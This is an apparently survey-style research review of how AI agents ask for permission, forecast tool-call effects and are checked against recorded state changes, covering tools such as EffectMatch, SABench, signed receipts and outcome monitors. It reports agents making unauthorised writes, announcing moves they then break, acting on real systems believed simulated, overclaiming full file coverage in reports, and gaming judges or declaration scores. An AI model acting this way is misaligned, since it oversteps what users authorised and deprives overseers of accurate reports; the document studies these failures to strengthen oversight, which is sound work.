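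Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, a program that reviews each call and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. But automatic review can leave users unsure who approved an action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most either prompted constantly or relied on automatic review that users could barely see or control. When they set a permission to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, the agent still created an email draft without asking.

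Another way to reduce prompts is to let the command run but hold back its effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user reviews the files that changed instead of predicting the changes from a script. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts, and users had to step in less. But this only works for changes that software can hold back. It can't reverse sending an email or reading a password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

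### What the call leaves out

If an approval step met all four of Weng's conditions, the user would know exactly which action was about to run but might still not know whether to allow it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool is allowed, the recipient is correct and the prompt is accurate. But the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private, and nothing in the final call shows this.

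The researchers asked 80 people to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
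| The same facts, with the consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row roughly matches what a faithful display of the call shows, and people still approved more than two-fifths of the unsafe requests. They did better when they could also see the instructions and the earlier steps. Stating the consequence, such as that report.csv came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, may have helped further. But with only 20 people per interface, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance (the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more).

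The experiment assumed that the consequence statements were correct. In real use, a trusted monitor would supply them instead of the agent, using its record of where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately, without participants, and it detected 89.2% of 120 scripted violations. Monitors like this can supply some of the information missing from the call, but only about effects they can track. For the cancelled meeting, a faithful display would show the delete operation and the event's identifier, but not the six emails, because the calendar service sends them after it receives the call. The agent may know about the emails from the tool's description.

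The call also doesn't show why the agent is making it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended partly on an action's risk, its scope and whether it fitted the task. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the agent is clearing out temporary files or has misunderstood the request. The agent can explain what it believes it is doing, and the user can compare that with what they wanted.

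People seem to engage with this kind of explanation. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about how to do the work rather than safety, but users still seem to read a plan more critically than a command.

Declarations are therefore still useful alongside a faithful display of the call. Weng's design keeps the agent's account on the screen but labels it as untrusted. For the cancelled meeting, the application would show the exact delete request. The agent would add that it is cancelling the event because the user asked, that six people will be notified, and that another team could then book the room. The user can't confirm any of this from the call, but they can ask to speak to the attendees first.

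## How well models predict what a tool call will change

An honest declaration states what the agent expects a tool call to do, so it is only as accurate as the agent's forecast. Before calling a false declaration dishonest, an overseer therefore needs to know how often an agent with the same information would mispredict the call's effects.

Forecasts go wrong for three main reasons, all of which could apply to the cancelled meeting. The agent may not know everything the tool does, for example because the tool's description doesn't mention notices to attendees. Other people or systems may react to the call, as when another team books the room a minute later. Or the agent may be mistaken about the current state, and think the event is a private reminder when six people have accepted an invitation. The agent could learn about the notices from a better tool description and about the guests by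 reading the event first, but neither would show it that another team is about to book the room.

### Early tests

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could predict the result of an action on a website. They recorded people carrying out 100 tasks on simulated sites, then showed each model a page and the correct next action and asked which of two pages would follow. The wrong option was a similarly worded page from the same session. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

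These models are now well out of date, but a second experiment is still informative because it shows that GPT-4o could use accurate forecasts even though it was poor at making them. It picked the right action from ten candidates 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when the researchers also showed it the page each action would lead to.

Models can mispredict an action's effects even when they know the rules. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested models by giving them written descriptions of small worlds, such as blocks on a table, and asking what would be true after certain actions. GPT-4o correctly answered 59.75% of true-or-false questions about effects after a single action, and 53.97% after 19. Part of the difficulty is the frame problem, which is how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. Declarations have this problem too, because "this call deletes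 the event" implies that nothing else important will change.

### Training models to predict results

A "world model" is a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced two world models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, MCP tools and other software. Given the interaction history and the latest action, each model writes out the response it predicts from the environment.

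Some of that output is impossible to predict, so the team's benchmark is stricter about some kinds of content than others. The result of a calculation must match exactly. The version number of software that was already installed only has to be plausible, and a timestamp only needs the right format and range. Anyone checking declarations would need similar rules to avoid penalising agents for details they couldn't have known.

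The larger Qwen model had the best average score, 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The highest score on MCP tool calls was 70.10, while the highest on web searches was 37.82. These scores average five ratings, including one for format, so they aren't percentages of correct predictions. All three language models tested as judges rated factual accuracy as the weakest of the five qualities and format and consistency as the strongest, so predicted results tend to look more reliable than they are.

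During training, the model also learned to add remarks to its predictions that raised the judge's score, such as that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. The team countered this with automatic checks and stricter matching. Using a language model to judge declarations during training could cause the same problem.

The Qwen team also measured the accuracy of predictions an agent made while working. They trained a smaller model to predict results, then ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Wherever its reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen next, they compared the prediction with the actual result. Accuracy was 69.9% before training and 78.3% after.

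Those percentages cover only the turns in which the model chose to make a prediction. The other turns may have been easier or harder to predict. Training may also have changed when the model made predictions, in which case the two figures cover different sets of commands. If an overseer required the agent to declare the effects of every call beforehand, its accuracy could be quite different.

World models of this kind also learn to predict the environment's reply, which may contain little information about what changed. Deleting a file from the command line usually prints nothing, and the calendar services described earlier return an empty response when they cancel a meeting. A model could predict both replies perfectly without predicting that cancelling the meeting would send an email to six people.

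### Predicting better and acting better

After training in prediction, the smaller Qwen model also did better on seven agent benchmarks. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. The Qwen team attributes these gains to the model getting better at predicting before it acts.

Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) tested this kind of explanation in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two text environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). They rewarded one version of the model when its prediction resembled what happened next, a second when its prediction resembled an observation from a different point in the data, and a third at random.

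Another language model then judged 1,200 new predictions in each environment. A prediction counted as correct if it captured the action's effect, whatever its wording. It didn't have to include details the agent couldn't foresee, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Inventing an event or predicting success for an action that failed counted as an error. The criteria don't specifically mention omitted effects, which are the main problem with a declaration like "event deleted".

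| Training | ALFWorld: correct predictions | ALFWorld: tasks solved | ScienceWorld: correct predictions | ScienceWorld: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 36.7% | 0.7% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 33.9% | 1.3% |

The task columns show success on a single attempt, and the ALFWorld results come from a version that lists the available actions. Training on mismatched outcomes made the model's predictions much worse, yet the model solved three times as many ALFWorld tasks as before. Without the list of actions, the model trained on true outcomes solved 9.0% of tasks, fewer than the models trained on mismatched outcomes (14.5%) or random rewards (14.3%).

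Che and colleagues found that all these kinds of training made the model compare more alternatives before acting and get stuck in loops less often. The pattern also held on VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots. Training with random rewards there raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%.

The audit shows that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at forecasting, so researchers need to measure forecasts directly. Training on true outcomes improved forecasts by 11 percentage points in ALFWorld and 35 in ScienceWorld, but random rewards alone produced a gain of 7 points in ALFWorld. The audit used small models and mostly simple worlds, so it doesn't establish what caused the Qwen team's gains.

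### Overconfidence

Agents' forecasts also tend to be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

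Agents don't necessarily get better at predicting with experience. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote algorithms and predicted a range for each one's score. The actual score fell within the range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and most of the scores outside the range were below it. The predictions didn't improve during a run, even though the agents could see how earlier ones had turned out.

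An outside program may be able to correct an agent's forecasts instead. *ToolSched* (2026) compared agents' estimates of the computing resources a call would need with the resources it used, across 1,573 calls. The memory estimates were off by an average of 420 MB, and a system that adjusted them reduced the average error to 43 MB. Overseers could adjust other numerical forecasts in a similar way, but this wouldn't help with an effect that the agent never mentioned.

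### Missing tools

The most basic forecast is whether the agent can do the task at all. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this by making tasks impossible. They ran three strong models on tasks from four public benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% could not be done with the remaining tools.

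Each agent was told to decide whether the task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. Averaged across the benchmarks, nine models wrongly went ahead in between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. Larger models weren't always better; the biggest Llama 3.1 model, for example, did worse than a smaller one.

The researchers also read 100 of the cases where a model had gone ahead. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. If so, some of the errors reflect familiarity with the test rather than poor forecasting.

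Error rates were considerably lower when one model planned the task and another carried it out, ranging from 2.6% to 19.6% across pairs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to work out which capabilities the task needs, and so notices when one is missing. Requiring a declaration before the first call might have a similar benefit. The error rate needs to be read alongside performance on feasible tasks, because a system that refused every task would score 0%.

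### Effects in other systems

Even an agent that has the right tools and accurate descriptions of them can miss what other software does in response to its calls. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *World of Workflows*, using a copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. The copy contained 55 automatic workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which the agents couldn't see.

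Suppose an agent assigns a laptop to an employee. If the employee now has more than three assets, a workflow lowers their security clearance by one level. That change triggers another workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only that its assignment succeeded.

The researchers asked models to predict every database change that a call would cause, including the table, the column, and the old and new values. If P is the set of predicted changes and A is the set of actual ones, the score for a call is

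|P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|,

so both missing and invented changes lower it. The models tested included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and accuracy was below 30%. They consistently predicted too few changes. They would expect a new support incident to appear in the incident table, for example, but miss the record that the system also added to a table of performance metrics.

The score is stricter than an overseer would need. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to confusing readable names with the database's internal identifiers. That confusion would hardly matter in a declaration written for a person, though the missing side effects would.

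Much of the difficulty came from a lack of information. When the researchers showed agents a log of the changes after each call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30% of a separate set of tasks without breaking a constraint, up from 4%, and GPT-5.1 completed 14%, up from 2%. Even with the logs, both agents failed most of the tasks.

An agent that can't know about the workflows is honest if it declares only the laptop assignment. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) proposes software that works out such hidden rules and keeps them in a ledger. Once the ledger records that a fourth asset lowers an employee's clearance, the agent has reason to expect that change, so omitting it from the next declaration would be dishonest.

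### Mistaken surroundings

An agent can often check the current state before it acts, but sometimes the evidence is unclear. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes tasks where a call returns an inconclusive reply, like the interrupted invoice payment described earlier. An honest declaration for a second payment attempt would have to mention the risk of paying twice.

An agent can also be wrong about its whole environment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from cybersecurity tests. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet, and they acted on real systems.

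Anthropic studied three of the models in depth, and they described their situation differently. Claude Mythos 5 generally wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it.

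In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have acted on real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now says the models' statements alone didn't justify such strong claims about their beliefs. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of actions.

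Anthropic attributes this gap to biased reasoning, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. But the model acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Its answers to people may therefore have differed somewhat from what it would have said privately.

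At the start of the test, the agent could honestly have declared that a call would affect only a simulation, because its instructions gave it grounds to believe so. Those grounds disappeared as evidence accumulated that the systems were real. Repeating the declaration would then have been dishonest by the standard used here, even if the agent sincerely believed it.

Overseers could use Anthropic's comparison to investigate other false declarations. If fresh copies of the model make the same mistake when given the same evidence, the agent probably lacked the information or the ability to do better. If the copies notice what the agent missed, the evidence supported a more accurate declaration, but the comparison can't show whether the agent was biased or lying.

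## Checking declared effects against recorded ones

An overseer has to find out that a declaration was false before asking why. To do this, the overseer compares what the agent said a call would change with what the call actually changed, using records the agent can't write to.

Planning software already makes a similar check. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), designers list the effects that matter for each action, the planner works out their expected values in advance, and a monitor compares those values with the environment after the action. An agent's declaration is harder to check this way because it is usually prose.

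### The procedure

For a single tool call, the check has seven steps:

1. Store the declaration before the call runs, somewhere the agent can't edit it after seeing the result.
2. Take a snapshot of every system the call might affect. For the cancelled meeting, these are the calendar, the log of outgoing mail and the room-booking system.
3. Run the call.
4. Take a second snapshot and compute the state diff between the two.
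5. Remove changes that the call didn't cause, such as a colleague's edit to another event.
6. Translate the diff into the terms of the declaration. The calendar's database might record a new status code in one row, where the agent wrote "event deleted".
7. Match declared effects to observed ones, using rules fixed in advance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch that works in much the same way. In their main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's database command succeeds, but an automatic rule in the database also inserts a notification that nobody approved. If A is the list of approved changes and E the list of actual ones, then

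E = A ⊎ {insert notification}.

The symbol ⊎ combines two lists and keeps duplicates, so two identical emails count as two effects. Because E differs from A, EffectMatch cancels both changes before they become permanent.

EffectMatch returns one of three verdicts: "exact" if E equals A, "diverged" if they differ, and "indeterminate" if the system can't establish that its record of changes is complete. A checker for declarations also needs the third verdict, or it will count gaps in its own records as errors by the agent.

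In EffectMatch, the application writes the list of approved changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the agent supplied either this list or the record of actual changes, it would be vouching for itself. Grading the agent's own account requires the agent to write the declaration, but the record must still come from another source. A perfect match then shows that the agent predicted the effects, and the overseer still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

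Both lists need a shared vocabulary for the translation step. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that converts tools' descriptions and their observed behaviour into the same kinds of facts, such as whether a tool uses the network or changes stored data. EffectMatch can count the writes to each table, or it can also record which item changed and its new value. If it only counts writes, moving a meeting to 3 p.m. looks the same as moving it to 5 p.m.

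*UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes the request an agent sends, the change the remote service makes, and the result the task called for, such as a balanced account. The snapshots also have to record the change from the service's own records, because a log of requests can't show whether an interrupted payment went through.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe how well a declaration matches the record. Precision is the share of declared effects that occurred, and recall is the share of observed effects that the agent declared. If D is the set of declared effects and O the set of observed ones,

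precision = |D ∩ O| / |D| and recall = |D ∩ O| / |O|.

For the cancelled meeting, the agent declared only "event deleted". The records show that the service deleted the event, emailed the attendees and released the room. The one declared effect occurred, so precision is 1. The agent declared one of the three effects, so recall is 1/3.

The overseer may care more about some effects than others. Each effect e can then have a weight w(e), and

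weighted recall = (sum of w(e) over D ∩ O) / (sum of w(e) over O).

With weights of 1 for the event, 3 for the emails and 1 for the room, weighted recall is 1/5. If the six emails instead count as six separate effects and every effect has equal weight, recall falls to 1/8. Overseers therefore need to set both the weights and what counts as one effect before they see the declaration.

Low recall doesn't prove dishonesty. Macro's tool description mentions the emails but not the room, so an agent relying on it had grounds to declare only two of the three effects. The highest recall it could honestly have reached was 2/3, or 0.8 when the effects are weighted. An overseer who wants to measure honesty should compare the agent's score with that maximum instead of with 1.

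Reporting precision and recall separately also helps. Gupta and colleagues combine them in their score for predicted database changes, which divides the number of correct predictions by the number of effects in either the predicted or the recorded list. "Event deleted" scores 1/3 on that measure because it omits two of the three real effects. A declaration that lists all three real effects and six that never happen also scores 1/3, although an overseer would object to the false effects rather than to omissions.

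Precision and recall both need a rule for empty lists, because both are 0/0 when an agent correctly declares that a search will change nothing. Counting such cases as perfect is reasonable, but an agent that mostly reads data could then get a high average without ever predicting a change correctly. Evaluators should therefore average the calls that changed something separately from those that didn't.

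### How two benchmarks check the final state

Some simulated environments already record what agents change. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, and grades an agent by running tests on the changes to the apps' databases. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed, whether existing requests are intact, and whether each new request has the right amount for its recipient.

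*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested how well such checks detect unrequested effects by repeating the last write in correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks. The repeat added no recorded change in 33 cases. Of the other 15, the tests caught nine and passed six. In the dinner task, the tests match requests to recipients but don't count them, so an agent could send a coworker two requests and still pass. With a count added, the tests caught all six missed duplicates and still passed every correct run.

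The tests were much better at detecting missing or incorrect work, rejecting all 168 runs with such errors. They reliably check whether the requested change happened, but not whether the agent changed anything else. Abrich chose the edits after reading the tests' code, so these numbers don't show how often real agents pass the tests despite extra effects. But agents do repeat payment requests in practice, and in AppWorld's own baseline runs they sent the same request twice in 29 failed attempts.

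Abrich found another weakness in WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents fill in forms in a browser. A script on the page records any change to a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases that record. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field, so effects need to be recorded where the action can't erase them.

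Such gaps arise partly because test authors can't foresee every unrequested effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass through the trace to look for these effects. A full state diff makes this easier because it lists every change in the state it covers, including unexpected ones.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the airline and shop tasks, the final database must match the expected one exactly (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026), so the check would catch an unrequested change to an order. The phone tasks use only assertions about the final state, such as that the customer's phone is connected, and that assertion would miss an unrequested change to the customer's plan.

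The phone tasks also show why background changes need attention, because the simulated customer has tools too and can turn off airplane mode at the agent's suggestion. Comparing the start and end states would reveal that change, but only the log of who made each call shows that the customer made it.

Neither benchmark grades declarations, but researchers could adapt both to do so by comparing the recorded changes with the agent's declaration instead of with the expected result.

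### SABench

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced SABench, the source of the figures on unauthorised writes given earlier. Each of its 201 tasks comes with a list of the writes that the user authorised. A program extracts the successful writes W from the trace, replays them on the starting state to see whether the agent reached the goal, and then computes

unauthorised writes = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit).

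Here A_explicit is the task's list, and the only bookkeeping A_implicit allows is marking an email as read when the agent has also handled it in another way.

In one SABench task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's emailed complaint about a timeout. The system also contains an open support ticket about the same problem. Four of the 11 models answered the email and then added a comment to the ticket. They reached the goal, but SABench counts the comment as unauthorised because the user hadn't asked for it.

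The overall rate across 2,211 runs was 15.2%. It was 38.8% on the 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two, and 8.4% on the rest. By model, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These rates depend on which writes the researchers counted. If only writes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%. When three people judged 106 of the writes, they reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

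SABench scores only what agents do, not what they say about it. On 115 of the harder tasks, however, the researchers told three models to list all their intended writes before making any, which is close to a declaration. In a separate condition, they told the models to stop and ask before writing to outsiders or to anything the user hadn't named.

| Model | Unauthorised writes, usual prompt | Listing writes first | Asking first |
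|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 20.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 13.0% | 7.0% |

The figures are shares of runs with at least one unauthorised write. Listing writes first clearly helped only Qwen 3.5 Plus, since the other two reductions could be due to chance. It lowered task success by 2 to 7 percentage points, compared with 13 to 17 for asking first. The researchers didn't score the lists. Comparing them with the writes that followed would have given the precision and recall of the models' declarations.

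### Comparing stated plans with actions

Several projects check what agents write. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with AppWorld's execution records. Under its timing rule, the output of code run in one turn can count as known to the agent only from the next turn. The same rule protects honest declarations from being judged deceptive, because an effect that first appears in a call's result can't show that the agent was hiding it beforehand.

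They also describe an earlier benchmark, SPADE-Bench by Bu and colleagues, which measures spontaneous deception by comparing agents' plans with their actions. This is closer to checking declarations, but plans, like those Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, may list actions without their effects.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared the moves that agents announced in a sustainability game with the moves they then made. The two differed in 44% of cases even when the agents weren't permitted to lie, and in 65% when they were. Some agents named one target and attacked another, or promised peace and then attacked.

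A mismatch could also mean that the agent changed its mind. *When Agents Lie* checks for this by recording each agent's private plan before its public announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the announcements that agents broke had already contradicted their private plans. The agents were playing games with rivals and announcing their own intentions, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would misdescribe a tool call. A private record would still be useful for tool calls, because if an agent's notes mention the emails and its declaration doesn't, the omission was probably not an oversight.

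### Signed tool receipts

A full state diff is often unavailable, so some systems check the agent's account against the tool's results. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the software running the tools issue a receipt for each call. The receipt holds the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results, and facts such as who sent an email. The software signs the receipt with a key that the model is never given, so the model can't forge one.

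When the model answers the user, it labels each claim with the receipt that supports it. A program then looks up the receipt and compares it with the claim. If the model reports finding five emails but the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. It can also flag a claim about a call that never happened, because that call has no receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 example responses, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught fewer of the inferences presented as facts (82.3%), partly because it relies on the model to label its own inferences. The system flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common error types average 87%.

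*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes receipts that tie each claim in an answer to a passage in a source and to the run that produced it. The paper's checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a receipt or source from elsewhere, and took about two milliseconds per run. But a genuine receipt can still fail to support its claim, and a simple test for support, based on shared words, accepted all 16 claims written to fool it.

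Receipts work best for reports, because a declaration comes before there is any result to cite. They also can't cover effects that the result leaves out, such as the cancellation emails.

### Outcome monitors

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) compare a tool's results with what the tool normally returns. Their program extracts patterns that held in every successful run, such as that prices are positive or that an order's status is one of a few known words. If a later result breaks a pattern, the monitor adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent decides what to do next.

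In simulated workflows, the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults (bad results that arrived in the expected format) and 1.39% of normal results. Across four models, the notes raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. They required no extra model calls and added about 7% to the cost of running the agent. Follow-up tests suggest that the gain came from the list of alternative tools, since notes without the list did no better than no notes.

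Detection fell to about 46% when the faults were modelled on real incidents and written by someone who didn't know which patterns the monitor used. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. It would also miss the cancellation emails, because an empty response is normal for that tool.

Monitors and receipts therefore have a more limited role than a state diff. But a monitor's note gives the agent a reason for doubt, which the agent has to mention for its report to be honest.

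Checking the actual state can also help the agent correct its own account. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), some tool responses reported success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Giving agents a check of the final state raised the score for correct final claims by 0.28 across 144 matched pairs of runs. The benefit varied between models, perhaps because some already checked without prompting.

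### Dry runs and previews

Some programs offer a dry run, which lists what an action would do without doing it. For example, Git's `clean` command deletes files that Git isn't tracking, but with the option `-n` it only lists them. A dry run shows only the effects that the program's developers included, so a dry run of a calendar cancellation might list the deleted event but leave out the emails it would send.

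A sandbox preview goes further by running the real operation on a copy or in a form that software can cancel. EffectMatch does this with database transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. It runs the agent's command inside a transaction and holds the transaction open. It then forces any postponed database rules to run, collects all the resulting changes and compares them with the approved list. In the invoice example, this reveals the extra notification while the system can still remove it.

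Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 15 database and business tasks for which they had written the approved changes in advance. It rejected all 144 incorrect outcomes they had planted and accepted all 45 correct runs. In the business tasks, a simpler system that cancelled changes only when a tool reported an error let through all 117 incorrect outcomes. Holding and comparing the changes added about one millisecond in typical business tasks, and checking the database's configuration added about 15 milliseconds in a separate test.

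They also showed why an observed preview can succeed where review of the request cannot. They built 38 pairs of operations with identical requests, where one operation in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the requests, allowing eight and blocking or escalating the other 30. Because both operations in a pair had the same request, these decisions let through eight hidden effects and held up 30 harmless operations. Comparing the actual changes distinguished the two operations in all 38 pairs.

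If a preview is meant to inform the overseer, the agent should see it before declaring effects and include what it shows. If the preview is meant to test the agent's forecasts, the agent has to declare first, because otherwise it can copy the preview.

Previews, like the file system YoloFS, work only for changes that software can hold back. A sandbox could intercept an email, but that wouldn't show how the real mail server or the recipient would have reacted. If a service can't hold back a change, EffectMatch can only read the state afterwards and stop any further work that depends on it.

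### Where checking fails

Gaps in the records can make a poor declaration look good. If the checker compares only snapshots of the calendar, it detects one effect, so "event deleted" now has a recall of 1. An agent that also declares the emails gets a precision of 1/2, because the checker can't detect them. Training on these scores would teach agents to leave out effects that the checker can't detect. EffectMatch reduces this problem by running an operation only if it can observe or block every known route to a lasting change. This takes careful setup for each system, and many outside services don't give customers that much access.

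Delayed effects create a similar problem. If the second snapshot comes before the room's scheduled update, a correct declaration will look false. Waiting longer gives the effect time to appear, but it also gives other people more time to make their own changes.

EffectMatch prevents such interference on its own database by locking the relevant tables from the first snapshot until the transaction ends. Other users can't change those tables until then, which may be unacceptable on a busy system. Outside services usually don't offer such a lock. When Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch with GitHub, it detected every altered issue title, but reading the title afterwards couldn't show who had altered it. If the checker can't separate the agent's changes from other people's, it should record the result as indeterminate.

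A call can also match its declaration exactly and still break the user's instructions because of something that happened earlier, as with the report.csv file built from private invoices. *Cordon* (2026) states the general limit that a checker can't reliably tell which actions to allow if a permitted history and a forbidden one look the same to it.

Agents can also exploit the scoring through the way they write declarations. The table shows how five declarations for the cancelled meeting would score if each declared effect had to name a specific change:

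| Declaration | Precision | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event deleted | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Event deleted, attendees emailed | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| All three effects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Calendar data and related services may change" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three effects and nine that don't occur | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The vague declaration in the fourth row is true of almost any calendar call. Under strict matching rules, it scores zero on recall because it doesn't identify any of the three effects. A lenient checker might accept it as covering all three and give it full marks on both measures. Language models and word-matching programs can both make this mistake, so each declared effect should state the operation, the object and, where it matters, the new value.

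The padded declaration in the last row includes every real effect, so its recall is 1, but the padding lowers its precision to 1/4. Padding matters to overseers because the emails are hard to notice in a list of twelve effects.

Precision can also penalise an honest warning. For example, an agent might retry an interrupted payment and declare that the customer may be charged twice. If no second charge occurs, a checker that treats every declared effect as a definite prediction would count the warning as false, even if the agent had correctly put the risk at one in ten.

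## How accurately agents report their work in ordinary use

Researchers have checked reports far more often than declarations, because coding agents already end most jobs with a report and the trace needed to check it is usually saved. In several studies, the agents had working tools and nobody pressured them to mislead. Estimates from these studies of how often reports are wrong range from under 2% to more than half, mainly because the studies count different things.

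### Claiming to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench in September 2026 to test whether agents reviewing a collection of files read all of them and, if not, disclose that. The five tasks include auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection has at least 100 files but fits within the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once). In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and gave it no reason to hide anything.

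A program checks the trace to see which files the agent "touched". A file counts as touched if a tool result showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A single search hit is enough, but the file's name alone doesn't count. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job, also count. The test is deliberately lenient. An agent passes if it saw one such line from every file, so an agent that fails has left at least one file essentially unread. Of the runs that passed, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

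Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of untouched files to see whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed full coverage.

Across 1,140 runs of 12 models, 67.9% were incomplete. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed full coverage or failed to disclose the gap. These misleading reports make up 54.6% of all runs. The table shows five of the models, with the last three columns giving shares of the incomplete runs:

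| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Left out the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
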